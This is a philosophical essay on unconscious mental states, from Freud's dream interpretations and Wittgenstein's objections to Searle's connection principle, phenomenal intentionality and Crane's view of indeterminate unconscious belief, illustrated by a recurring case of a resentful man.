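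Neil Levy (2015) proposed that implicit attitudes are "patchy endorsements", which have enough structure to enter into some inferences but miss too many others to count as beliefs. This fits the mixed evidence better than calling them either pure associations or ordinary beliefs. Levy's view may also fit the resentful man. His state might keep him away at Christmas, yet not change if his father wrote to explain that the house was the father's own idea. In that case, his wife would be right that he resents his brother, but she would have less reason to say he believes his brother talked their father into it.

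## Does the person's own assent decide what an unconscious state means?

The woman who dreamt of the theatre accepted Freud's interpretation, while the man with the Christmas colds rejects his wife's. This seems to make Freud's case stronger than the wife's, because we usually treat people as the final authority on their own minds. But the woman had not known she regretted her early marriage until Freud suggested it, so it is unclear how much her agreement adds. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought agreement was the proper test of such an interpretation, though Freud came to think it proved very little.

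### Reasons, causes and jokes

Wittgenstein both admired and distrusted Freud. He discussed Freud's work in his 1932–33 Cambridge lectures, where his student Alice Ambrose took notes, and in conversations with his friend Rush Rhees in the 1940s.

Wittgenstein (1979), in *Lectures on Philosophy*, distinguishes two kinds of answer to the question "Why did you do that?" One gives a cause, which is a hypothesis that we test by experiment. The other gives a reason. If someone says he went into a room because there was a lecture, his reason may be nothing more than the one he gives when asked. Someone who has multiplied 13 by 25 can justify the answer by repeating the calculation, but no experiment could justify it.

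Freud thought that a joke often hides a wish, such as the wish to slander someone, and that we can learn through analysis why we laughed when we don't know ourselves. Suppose a clerk laughs at a joke about a pompous bishop, and an analyst suggests that he was really laughing at his manager. If the clerk agrees, the analyst considers the interpretation successful. Wittgenstein objected that nobody finds the cause of a stomach ache by getting the patient to agree to it. If the clerk's agreement is the test, the analyst has found a reason for the laughter and mistaken it for a cause.

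Wittgenstein accepted that the clerk would not have been conscious of this reason when he laughed. We can call the reason subconscious, but he thought this was only a way of speaking, and that Freud was wrong to write as if he had discovered new regions of the mind. He said the difference between a conscious and an unconscious thought is not like the difference between a chair we see and one we don't.

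Wittgenstein compared Freud's method to art criticism, in which a critic places things side by side until the listener notices something. Syrigos, in *Wittgenstein on Freud’s Interpretation of Dreams*, quotes a similar comparison from Wittgenstein's conversations with Rhees. A hand and part of a face on a scrap of canvas make no sense until a painter extends the canvas and fills in the arm and the body. Interpretation gives a dream new surroundings in the same way, so that "in a sense the dreamer re-dreams". Syrigos concludes that the interpreted dream is, strictly speaking, a different dream.

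This describes well how the woman with the theatre tickets came to see a pattern of foolish hurry in her dream. Her agreement shows that the pattern made sense to her, but not that she had regretted her marriage before the dream or that the regret caused the dream. A painter could also complete the hand and face in more than one way, and each picture might satisfy the person looking at it.

Wittgenstein complained to Rhees that Freud never shows where an interpretation should stop, and that Freud sometimes lets the patient decide which interpretation is right and sometimes lets the doctor decide. He also thought people accept Freud's explanations because they find them attractive, and called the theory "a powerful mythology". In 1943 he suggested that a scientific treatment of a dream would start from the dreamer's report, predict which memories the dreamer could be brought to recall, and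 check whether the prediction came true.

In *Through the Psychoanalytoscope* (London Review of Books), Frank Cioffi is surprised that Wittgenstein, like Grünbaum, insists on experiments. The demand seems too strict, because a man who trips over his cat knows what made him fall without having to repeat it.

In 1963 Donald Davidson raised a more serious difficulty for the sharp division between reasons and causes. People often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. The resentful man hates the drive to his brother's house, which would be a good reason to stay at home, and he would readily agree that it was his reason. But if his brother moved to the next street and the man still fell ill every Christmas, the drive would look like an excuse. Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. The man's agreement can't settle which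 reason kept him at home, though it may settle what he regards as a good reason for staying there.

### MacIntyre on the patient's eventual avowal

Alasdair MacIntyre gave assent a more limited role in *The Unconscious* (1958). He thought Freud had done two things without separating them. Freud had extended words such as "motive" and "intention" to behaviour in which the person sees no motive, which MacIntyre regarded as a real achievement because it lets us describe patterns we would otherwise miss. For example, one forgotten birthday means little, but a man who also makes a sour remark and has a cold every Christmas may appear to have a grievance. Freud had also proposed an unobservable entity, the unconscious, to explain such behaviour, and MacIntyre doubted that this explained anything the description had not already made clear.

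In ordinary life, we find out what people intend partly by asking them. If nothing a person said could count for or against an unconscious intention, it would be hard to see why we should call it an intention. MacIntyre therefore connected unconscious intentions with the person's later acknowledgement of them. In his view, a patient may deny the intention for months, but if he never acknowledges it, the analyst was mistaken.

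MacIntyre's condition makes sense of early denials, and it explains why an unconscious motive belongs to the person in a way that a twitch of the eyelid does not. But some patients leave treatment or die before they avow the motive, so the condition has to concern what a patient would avow if the analysis went well. We then need to know what "well" means, because a patient might avow almost anything after ten years with a persuasive analyst. If an analysis goes well only when the patient comes to avow the motives he really has, then he must have had them before he avowed them. His avowal would accurately report those motives but would not make them his.

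### What Freud made of "yes" and "no"

Freud (1937), in *Constructions in Analysis*, replied to a critic who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". The critic's complaint was that analysts took a patient's agreement as confirming an interpretation and treated disagreement as resistance, which also confirmed it. Freud admitted that a patient's "no" seldom made him give up an interpretation, but defended himself by saying that he did not trust a "yes" either.

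Freud was writing about what he called constructions, in which the analyst tells the patient about a forgotten piece of the patient's early life. The analyst might say, for example, that the patient had thought his mother belonged only to him until a new baby arrived. A patient may agree because he recognises that this is true, or because agreeing is a convenient way to keep something else hidden. If he disagrees, he may occasionally be right, but Freud thought it far more likely that he was resisting, or that the construction was incomplete.

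For Freud, a patient's "yes" to a construction had value only if new memories followed that completed and extended it. He also took remarks such as "I should never have thought of that" to mean that he was right about the patient's unconscious. Slips of the tongue could also count as confirmation. When Freud suggested that one man thought a certain fee too high, the man intended to reply that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but said "ten shillings", a much smaller sum.

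Judging an interpretation by what the patient remembers next is better than relying on his agreement, because he has less control over what he remembers than over whether he says "yes". It also comes close to the scientific treatment that Wittgenstein later described to Rhees. Syrigos, citing the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, says that for Freud the dreamer is the final authority on what a dream means. That is hard to reconcile with the 1937 paper, where Freud says of a construction that "we require no direct agreement from the patient".

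But some of these signs are much weaker than Freud thought. People say "I should never have thought of that" about any surprising idea, including silly ones. To treat the remark as confirmation, we would need to know how often patients say it when the analyst is wrong, and Freud gave no figures.

### Could a patient's reaction show that the analyst is wrong?

Karl Popper argued that psychoanalysis was not a science, because its supporters could explain any behaviour and so nothing could refute it. Grünbaum (2009), in *Popper's Fundamental Misdiagnosis of the Scientific Defects of Freudian Psychoanalysis*, replies that Popper could not imagine behaviour that would count against the theory and wrongly concluded that there was none. Some of Freud's general claims could be refuted. He traced paranoia to repressed homosexual wishes, and in 1915 he published the case of a woman whose paranoia at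 first seemed to have a different source. The case would not have puzzled him if his theory had been compatible with any behaviour.

Popper's complaint is more convincing about single interpretations. Freud said that when a construction is wrong, the patient seems untouched by it, says neither "yes" nor "no", and produces nothing new. But he added that a reaction may only be late, and he set no time limit. With patients whose guilt makes them resist recovery, he took a marked worsening of their symptoms as a sign that the construction was right or nearly right. He compared the analyst to a servant in a farce who answers every question by saying that all will become clear in the course of future developments. An analyst could make an interpretation easier to test by writing down in advance which memories she expected and how long she would wait for them.

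Even a successful prediction proves little if the analyst suggested the memory to the patient. Freud wrote in 1937 that this danger had been "enormously exaggerated" and that he had never misused suggestion in this way. He had given a fuller answer during the First World War, when he said that an analyst can easily persuade a patient to believe a theory, but that this affects only the patient's opinions, not his illness. He argued that the patient overcomes his conflicts only if what the analyst tells him to look for matches what is really in him.

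Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument, since the interpretation must tally with the facts. It depends on the claim that only correct insight produces a lasting cure. But many people recover without treatment, or with treatments that have nothing to do with repressed wishes, and some may improve because they expect to. A. A. Derksen, in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, says that the same reasoning would work equally well for modern evangelists. Even a great improvement in a convert's life does not show that his new doctrine is true.

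Freud also pointed out that analysts, unlike hypnotists, examine the patient's attachment to them and try to dissolve it before treatment ends. If the patient stays well afterwards, he argued, suggestion cannot explain the recovery. This does distinguish analysis from hypnosis, but people often go on believing what a teacher taught them long after they stop admiring the teacher.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum cited the psychoanalyst Judd Marmor, who had collected evidence that therapists influence even their patients' "free" associations. Giuliana Mazzoni, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues tested something close to Freud's own method in 1999. They chose students who doubted that they had been through a certain upsetting event, such as being lost, before the age of three. A clinician then listened to some of them describe a dream and told them that it pointed to such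 an event. The clinician would have given the same interpretation whatever they had dreamt. Most of these students became more confident that the event had happened, and some described memories of it. Freud relied on new memories to distinguish a true "yes" from an empty one, but this experiment suggests that a baseless interpretation can produce them.

### Why avowals usually carry authority

A patient's agreement may be unreliable, but we usually trust what people say about their own minds. When a friend says "I'm angry with him", we don't usually ask for her evidence. Two recent accounts explain why, and both imply that a patient's assent may lack the authority an avowal normally has.

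In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran starts from how people answer questions about their beliefs. If someone asks a woman whether she believes the chemist's is open, she thinks about the day and the time rather than examining her mind. Her answer, "I believe it is", expresses her judgement about the shop. She has authority over what she believes because it is up to her to make that judgement based on the reasons, while an observer can only predict what she will conclude.

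David Finkelstein, in *Expression and the Inner* (2003), compares avowals with smiles and groans. A person can express her fury by saying "I'm furious with him", just as she could by slamming a door. Unlike the slammed door, the remark is also a statement, which can be true or false. On this view, a state is conscious if its owner can express it simply by saying that she has it. She may still express an unconscious anger by slamming doors, but not by saying "I am angry".

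Both philosophers allow that people can also find out about themselves as an observer would. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, illustrates the difference with two remarks. In the first, "I believe that snow is white", the speaker could drop "I believe" with almost no change in meaning. In the second, a man says he must believe that his father wants to kill him, though he had never realised it, because nothing else explains his own behaviour. He is talking about himself, not his father, and has inferred his belief from evidence.

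The resentful man would be in this position if he gave in to his wife and said "I suppose I must resent him". Moran discusses a similar case, in which a person in analysis becomes convinced that she feels betrayed by someone. When she asks herself whether that person betrayed her, she concludes that they did not, or that she cannot tell. Moran thinks this person knows about her attitude but cannot avow it, because it does not express her judgement. Finkelstein would say that she reports the feeling without expressing it, as she might report somebody else's.

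Moran's and Finkelstein's accounts differ over the nervous flyer, who says "I'm terrified" while judging that the plane is safe. Her words do not express a judgement that she is in danger, so on Moran's account she seems estranged from her fear. Finkelstein's account fits her better, because she did not infer her fear from her sweating hands, and anyone sitting next to her could hear it in her voice. Moran's account is more convincing about belief, since a person who says "I believe he cheated me, but he didn't" has not made up her mind.

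A person's avowal of a mental state has special authority only when it expresses that state. Insofar as the woman with the theatre tickets was only following Freud's reasoning, her agreement had no more authority than his interpretation.

She might later think about her marriage and say, with feeling, "It was absurd to marry so early." We should believe this avowal, but it would express what she thinks now. Freud's questions might have led her to form that judgement for the first time. Her authority over her present opinion does not extend to the cause of a dream she had before she heard his interpretation.

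### Sincere explanations that are wrong

Psychologists have tested how well people know the causes of their own choices through experiments where the researchers already knew the causes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many such cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pair furthest to the right was chosen by 40 per cent of them, and the pair furthest to the left by only 12 per cent. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit, sheerness or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

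In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs including "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely as other students to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Many explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such cases give an explanation that seems plausible, much as a stranger would, rather than observing the cause of their behaviour.

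Grünbaum used this work against psychoanalysis. If people cannot observe the causes of their behaviour, a patient who confirms that a repressed wish made him ill may have just adopted his analyst's theory. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, the critic Edward Rothstein agreed that such confirmation is not proof, but added that Freud had never thought we could observe our mental processes directly. He also criticised an experiment in which students watched a film of a teacher with a European accent, who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, and many insisted that these had made them dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson thought that the students disliked these traits because they disliked the teacher. Rothstein objected that nobody can act like a tyrant without changing his expression and mannerisms,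 so the students may have been right.

The stocking study has a similar problem. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) pointed out that shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and compared each with the best so far. Position would then have influenced their choices only through those comparisons. A shopper who said that the last pair seemed softer might have been right about why she chose it, though she did not know why it seemed softer.

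Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this difficulty by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three he used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed the swap immediately on 13 per cent of these three trials, and on at most 26 per cent when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Some people said they had chosen the woman for her earrings or her smile, when the woman they had really chosen had neither. These explanations were as confident and detailed as those for real choices.

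This effect, called choice blindness, occurs with moral opinions as well as faces. In 2012 Hall and colleagues secretly reversed two of each person's answers in a survey on moral questions, and 69 per cent of people accepted at least one of the reversed answers. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

The people in the first experiment were looking at a photograph when they answered, so some may have been describing what was attractive about that face rather than trying to remember why they had chosen a few seconds earlier. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that people detected 80 per cent of the swaps when a trained interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had made their choice, compared with 33 per cent without this help. So people can sometimes recover what led them to a choice, provided that the interviewer asks how they chose and does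 not offer an explanation, as an analyst does when proposing a construction.

The best-known example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In these patients, what appears on the left side of the visual field reaches the right half of the brain, which usually cannot speak. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenager known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

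The experimenters knew that the snow scene explained the shovel, because they had shown him the scene. But few people have had this operation, and those patients already had serious brain disorders. The separation between the hemispheres may also be less complete than his case suggests. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report that an object had appeared, wherever it was in view, whether they answered in words or with either hand. P.S.'s case shows that someone can give a false explanation fluently and with no sense of guessing, but it doesn't show that healthy people invent most of their explanations.

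### When agreement counts

P.S. could not have acknowledged that the snow was his reason for choosing the shovel, because the half of his brain that spoke had not seen it. Yet we have to mention the snow in the picture to explain why his left hand chose a shovel and not a lawnmower. Assent is therefore not necessary for a state's content to guide what a person does. The choice-blindness experiments show that it is not sufficient either, since people accepted and defended explanations of choices they had never made. When we ask what caused a dream or an action, the person's assent is evidence, and its value depends on how they came to give it.

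Suppose the woman with the theatre tickets had replied to Freud that, a month before the dream, she had written to her sister that she wished she had waited to marry. If Freud had known nothing about the letter and her sister still had it, the letter would be far better evidence than her agreeing with him any number of times, because it would show that she had the regret before he mentioned it.

A person's agreement does decide some things about what they think now. If the clerk says that the bishop now reminds him of his manager, then the bishop does remind him of his manager, and if the woman says after reflection that she married too early, that is what she now thinks. Wittgenstein was right about interpretations that aim only at this kind of recognition. Freud also claimed that the thought had already been affecting the person before anyone recognised it.

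When the resentful man says that his brother did nothing wrong, his wife should accept that this is his conscious judgement. She should also count it as some evidence against her theory, since people who believe that a brother has cheated them usually say so. But he has no special authority about why he catches cold in December. She would learn more about that by checking whether he still catches cold in the years when his brother goes abroad for Christmas.

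## Does content depend on consciousness?

A thought can guide what a person does even if he would deny having it. But content might still depend on consciousness in a weaker way. Perhaps the resentful man can believe that his brother talked their father into leaving him the house only if he is able to think so consciously. John Searle defended a view like this. Other philosophers have gone further and traced all content to what conscious experience is like.

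Neither view requires endorsement. Both concern awareness and feeling, so it would be enough for the thought about his brother to cross the man's mind, even if he dismissed it at once.

### Searle's connection principle

Someone who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. Her desire represents the liquid as water, and not under the other descriptions that are true of it. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), calls this feature of a mental state its aspectual shape. He uses it to argue for the connection principle, which says that any unconscious state with content could in principle become conscious. Put a little more briefly than in his own seven steps, the argument is:

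1. People really do have unconscious beliefs and desires.
2. Every belief and desire has an aspectual shape.
3. Facts about behaviour and neurons do not determine an aspectual shape.
4. While a state is unconscious, there are no facts about it except facts about neurons.
5. The only thing that could give such a state its aspectual shape is its capacity to cause a conscious thought with that shape.
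6. Therefore, an unconscious state with content must be able, in principle, to cause a conscious thought with that content.

Searle describes a man in a dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, although nothing is going on in his head except the activity of neurons. According to Searle, the man has this belief because his brain could produce the conscious thought that Denver is the capital. Similarly, we call the liquid in a bottle bleach because it can whiten things, even when it isn't whitening anything.

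This leaves room for much of what Freud described. A teenager who rebels against his school may be acting out of hatred for his father, and repression may stop him from ever realising it. Searle accepts such explanations, provided that the boy's brain can produce a conscious thought with that content. Beyond that, he thinks the old quarrel over whether unconscious mental states exist was largely about words. He compares it to the case of a woman with a bad back who sleeps soundly and then wakes in pain. We can say that the pain continued unconsciously, or that it stopped and started again, and Searle sees no factual difference between these descriptions.

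The principle rules out far more of cognitive science. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". If they learn an invented verb, "to bling", they pronounce "blinger" to rhyme with "singer". A linguist might explain this by a rule that speakers follow unconsciously and could never become aware of. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) argued that no mental rule exists in cases like this, only a brain mechanism that causes a pattern useful to the speaker.

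### Testing the premises

Searle says that people literally have unconscious beliefs and desires because these states explain behaviour. If we ascribed them only metaphorically, as when we say that a stream is looking for the easiest way downhill, they would explain nothing. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, considers a way to resist this argument. When a fish flees from a whale, a state of its brain carries information about the whale, which is enough to explain why it flees. But there may be no fact about whether the state represents a whale or joined whale parts. W. V. Quine had raised the same problem about a word that speakers of an unfamiliar language use whenever a rabbit runs past, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also joined rabbit parts. If human unconscious states are like the fish's, they have no aspectual shape and so no real content,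 and content would depend on consciousness even more closely than Searle thought.

The resentful man's state seems more selective than the fish's. Even if the anonymous donor who paid for his daughter's operation is his brother, the man resents him only as his brother, and would happily go to a dinner in the donor's honour. So Searle seems right that unconscious states can have aspectual shapes.

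The same example casts doubt on the premise that behaviour cannot determine an aspectual shape. Searle argues that any water-seeking behaviour is also H2O-seeking behaviour. This is true of a single trip to the tap, but in some situations the two desires lead to different behaviour. A thirsty woman who has never heard of H2O will pick up a bottle marked "water" and leave one marked "H2O". A follower of Sellars can say that her desire is for water because of differences like this in what prompts it and what it leads to.

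Searle replies that even if the woman says "I want water, but I don't want H2O", we still have to interpret her words, and more than one interpretation will fit everything she says and does. He relies on Quine's argument about rabbits. But that argument concerns contents that no behaviour could distinguish, whereas people do treat water differently from H2O and a brother differently from a donor. Searle also says that an aspectual shape must matter to the person whose state it is, but few people have ever cared whether they were thinking about rabbits or joined-up rabbit parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Robert Van Gulick argues that Searle smuggles consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape, and that things other than consciousness could account for aspectual shape on a more neutral notion of it.

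Kriegel raises a different difficulty by asking what gives a conscious thought its aspectual shape. If it is some natural relation between the thinker's brain and rabbits, an unconscious brain state might stand in the same relation to them. If it is something outside nature, most philosophers of mind would rather give up Searle's argument than accept that. Searle could answer that the natural fact is consciousness itself, which he regards as a higher-level process in the brain. But he would then need a separate argument that no unconscious brain process could give a state aspectual shape.

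Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle supports the appeal to consciousness only by saying that he can think of nothing else that would work. For all he has told us, they say, content might depend on the humidity or the time of day. This is a little unfair, because we know from our own experience what it is like to think of something as water, and nothing similar links content to the weather. But more serious rivals to consciousness include a state's role, its causes in the environment and its biological function. Searle dismisses these mainly because he thinks they cannot distinguish thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about rabbit parts.

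### States that can never become conscious

The principle also depends on what it means for a state to be able "in principle" to become conscious. Kriegel points out that bare possibility is too weak a standard, since an amoeba might have been conscious in some very different world, and we learn nothing about amoebas from that. He suggests that the state must be able to become conscious without any change in the laws of psychology.

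Searle himself imagines people with the brain state that in everyone else is the desire for water. They go and find water, but because of how their brains develop, they can never be aware of wanting it. This looks like a desire that could never become conscious, yet it explains what they do. Searle answers that the state can still produce a conscious desire, as it does in the rest of us, but that something in these people blocks it.

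Ned Block argued that this answer undermines Searle's own position. Suppose some people were conscious of using the rule about "finger" and "singer", and the same brain state underlay the rule in them and in us. By Searle's reasoning, our state could also produce awareness of the rule, and something in us must be blocking it. The rule would then be mental, and so would almost anything else that cognitive scientists propose. Searle could adopt a stricter test, but it might also exclude the desire of the people who look for water without knowing that they want it.

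Fodor and Lepore argue that Searle has not stated the principle in a way that is both plausible and controversial. It might mean only that for any unconscious thought, someone could have a conscious thought with the same content. Linguists can accept this, since they consciously think about grammatical rules in their work. Or it might mean that the very same state could have been conscious. But becoming conscious may change what a state does so much that it is no longer the same state. When people have a word on the tip of their tongue, they can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, so something in them is already responding to the word, but that state behaves very differently from consciously remembering it. Fodor and Lepore compare a whisper and a shout, which can have the same content but could hardly have been the same event.

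They admit that this objection is technical, but it matters for repression. In Freud's theory, a repressed wish causes symptoms and disguised dreams partly because it is unconscious. If the man admitted to himself that he resented his brother, and his colds then stopped, it would be unclear whether the old state had become conscious or a different one had replaced it.

Searle's account also has trouble with people whose conscious thoughts conflict with their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection from Christopher Peacocke. A manager might sincerely think that women are as able as men, but keep passing them over for promotion. He seems to have unconscious sexist beliefs, although the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have are not sexist. Searle could reply that the manager also has a blocked capacity for sexist thoughts, but the only reason to suppose so is the way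 he treats women. Searle insists that his argument is about what gives a state its content, not how we find out what that content is. But if we have to work out the blocked thought from the role the state already plays, that role could perhaps have given the state its content.

### Phenomenal intentionality

Searle ties unconscious content to conscious thoughts but says little about how conscious thoughts get their content. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that all original content comes from phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life. On this view, having the experience of seeing a red cube is enough to represent a red cube, without any further link to the world. All other content derives at least partly from states like this.

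The main motivation for phenomenal intentionality is that conscious thoughts seem to have definite contents that the physical facts do not determine. Its defenders say that a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not work out whether we were thinking about rabbits or joined-up rabbit parts. Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical example. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an invented operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so her answers don't show which she meant. Yet she seems to know, and defenders of phenomenal intentionality think this is because the two thoughts feel different.

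If a thought's content depends on what it is like to think it, even abstract thoughts must have their own distinctive feel. Terence Horgan and John Tienson use the example "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They say the experience changes when a reader switches between the two meanings. Opponents reply that the reader may just be picturing a train journey and then a spare room.

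Lennon, in *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, discusses an experiment that Robert Wilson performed on himself. Wilson had the thought that George Bush was president and noticed sounds and images from one of Bush's televised speeches. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing. Lennon replies that Wilson was attending to the imagery, so he could have missed a feeling that both thoughts shared. People can overlook their own feelings, but this reply makes it hard to see what would count against a phenomenal theory of thought.

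The example about relatives also fails to support the case for consciousness, which depends on thoughts that have different contents but exactly the same role. Someone who reads the sentence one way will expect a long drive, and someone who reads it the other way will expect guests, so the two thoughts differ in role as well as in feel. It is far from obvious that thinking about a rabbit feels different from thinking about its joined-up parts.

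The Stanford Encyclopedia notes another difficulty for the argument. If the physical facts don't determine a thought's content but consciousness does, then consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Anyone convinced that the mind is physical therefore has a reason to reject one of the premises.

### What to say about unconscious states

Stored beliefs do not seem to feel like anything. A person who knows that grass is green still knows it while thinking about lunch. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality therefore have to explain both stored and repressed beliefs.

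Galen Strawson denies that unconscious mental states have content. On his view, to believe something is only to be disposed to have certain conscious thoughts. David Pitt agrees about stored beliefs.

Others allow unconscious states to derive their content from conscious ones. For Searle, an unconscious state does so through its capacity to cause a conscious thought. For Brian Loar, and for Horgan and Tienson, it does so through its connections with many conscious states. The man's state, for instance, might be connected with his conscious memory of hearing the will and with his irritation when his brother phones.

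Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, objects that a disposition to produce content is not yet content. He thinks that calling it content is like saying a bomb is exploding now because it would explode if someone lit the fuse. Searle would prefer to compare it to bleach, which we call bleach even when it is in the bottle. But we call it bleach because of what it can do, and Searle wanted unconscious content to explain what a person is doing now. Suppose a teenager attacks his school out of unconscious hatred. If his hatred has content only in the sense that it could cause a conscious thought, that content does not seem to help explain why he is attacking the school now.

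Kriegel later proposed deriving unconscious content from an ideal interpreter, an imaginary being who is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except the facts about derived content. An unconscious state has a certain content if the interpreter would ascribe that content to it. Since the interpreter is conscious, all content still comes from consciousness. Kriegel's earlier paper explains the motive for such a view, which he finds in Colin McGinn. If a woman says she is flying to the capital of Georgia and boards a plane to Atlanta, we interpret her as believing that Atlanta is the capital. If an unconscious interpretation gave her state its content, that interpretation would need an interpreter too, and the series could end only with a conscious interpretation.

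An ideal interpreter makes no mistakes, so this proposal does not make the man's beliefs depend on his wife's guesses. But to decide what he believes, the interpreter would have to look at what prompts his state and what effects it has. If those facts cannot distinguish between two contents, the interpreter has no reason to choose one over the other, and if they can, the interpreter seems unnecessary.

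Angela Mendelovici thinks that all genuine content is phenomenal, and that even conscious thoughts have less of it than we suppose. She calls the rest of what we attribute to thoughts "derived mental representation", which she does not count as content in the strict sense. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), she explains it through the contents that people ascribe to themselves. This account fits someone who says "democracy" and would explain what she means by it, but it fits repression badly, because someone who represses a belief refuses to ascribe it to himself.

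Coleman's own solution is that the qualities of experience can exist when nobody is aware of them. He compares them to the colours on a reel of film, which are still there when the projector is off. The man would then have thoughts about his brother that are just like conscious ones, except that he is unaware of them. Pitt allows something similar for some unconscious processes active in a person at a given time, but not for stored beliefs.

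Coleman shows that arguments against unconscious qualities, which many philosophers find absurd, often assume what they set out to prove. Strawson, for instance, says that such a quality could no more exist without consciousness than a bend in a branch could exist without the branch. This assumes that the qualities are modifications of consciousness, which is the point in dispute. Still, answering objections does not show that unconscious qualities exist. Coleman's proposal also changes the original theory a good deal, because awareness is not what gives thoughts their content if qualities can do so while the thinker is unaware of them.

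These views give different answers about the man's belief that his brother talked their father into leaving him the house.

| View | What the man's unconscious state is | Does he believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | A disposition with no content | Only in the sense that he is disposed to have the conscious thought |
| Searle | A brain state that could cause the conscious thought | Yes, if the capacity exists and something is blocking it |
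| Loar, Horgan and Tienson | A state connected with his conscious memories and feelings | Yes, if it has the right connections |
| Kriegel | A state that an ideal interpreter would describe as this belief | Yes, if the interpreter would agree with his wife |
| Mendelovici | A state with no content in the strict sense | Not strictly, though it may be useful to say so |
| Coleman | A thought with the qualities of a conscious one | Yes, in the full sense, if such qualities exist |

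His wife would look for the same evidence whichever view she held.

### Crane's middle position

Most of these answers assume that the man either has a state with exactly this content or does not. Crane (2017) argues in *The Unity of Unconsciousness* that unconscious beliefs are seldom so definite. If each belief were a separate state with its own content, a person would have a definite number of beliefs, but nobody has any idea how to count them. Crane proposes instead that a person has a single unconscious worldview, made up of many connected dispositions. When we say what someone believes, we use a sentence as a simplified model of part of that worldview, much as physicists once used the solar system as a model of the atom.

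Crane imagines three people looking at the Houses of Parliament from Westminster Bridge. Alice is an expert on the British constitution, Bert thinks that "British" means "English", and Carol does not distinguish Parliament from the government. All three believe that the building is the British Parliament, though they would draw very different conclusions from that belief. The sentence "the building is the British Parliament" can be a good model of all three worldviews because it leaves out their differences.

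Sometimes no single sentence is a good model of what a person believes. Crane borrows an example from Daniel Dennett about Sam, an art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Crane adds that Sam has to nominate the ten best young artists for a major prize, in secret, and leaves his son out. Perhaps Sam never thought the paintings were good, or perhaps he does but has scruples about helping his own son. Crane thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Sam believes that his son is a great artist, because his dispositions conflict in too many ways.

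According to Crane, conscious judgements are usually more definite. When someone puts a belief into words, she may have to decide between possibilities that her worldview left open. The woman who dreamt of the theatre may therefore have partly discovered what she thought of her marriage and partly made up her mind about it. Crane says psychoanalytic interpretation mixes discovery and creation in this way. Freud made a stronger claim, that a particular thought had already caused the dream.

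Crane's view fits the case of the resentful man better than any row of the table does. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, describe beliefs as unconscious states that govern what we do and that, when all goes well, agree with what we consciously judge. The resentful man's unconscious states don't agree with his conscious judgments. His wife may be right that he resents his brother, but there may be no definite answer to whether he believes that his brother persuaded their father.

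In *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, Majeed argues that if unconscious beliefs are indeterminate for the reasons Crane gives, conscious states are indeterminate too. If all three people on the bridge consciously thought "That's the British Parliament", their ideas of Britain and of Parliament would differ as much as before. Crane can reply that consciously settling on one sentence rules out some possibilities, even if it leaves others open. That seems true of Sam, who might finally decide that his son has no talent. But the reply makes the difference between conscious and unconscious content a matter of degree.

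### How determinate must content be?

Jerome Wakefield's dissertation, *Do Unconscious Mental States Exist?* (2001), compares Freud with Searle. Wakefield takes Freud to have held that conscious and unconscious states share the same essence, representation by the brain, and that consciousness is an addition to it. Wakefield argues that conscious content is determinate, so on Freud's view unconscious content must be determinate too. But he agrees with Searle that neither behaviour nor neurons can make unconscious content determinate. He thinks that other accounts that leave out consciousness can't do so either, and nor can those that rely on causal links between unconscious and conscious states. He concludes that Freud's argument fails.

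Crane instead reads Freud as holding that the unconscious has a wholly different nature from consciousness. Freud's writings support both readings, since he believed that latent thoughts were much like conscious ones but repressed wishes were not.

Wakefield does not accept the connection principle either, because he thinks real content requires more than a capacity to cause conscious thoughts. He proposes that an unconscious brain state has content if its natural function is to represent what a certain conscious thought represents. A natural function, in his sense, is an effect for which natural selection favoured the mechanism. This proposal works well for memory. If a woman learns that Denver is the capital of Colorado and then stops thinking about it, her brain plausibly has the function of preserving what she learned. The proposal is harder to apply to the resentful man, who may never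 have consciously thought that his brother cheated him.

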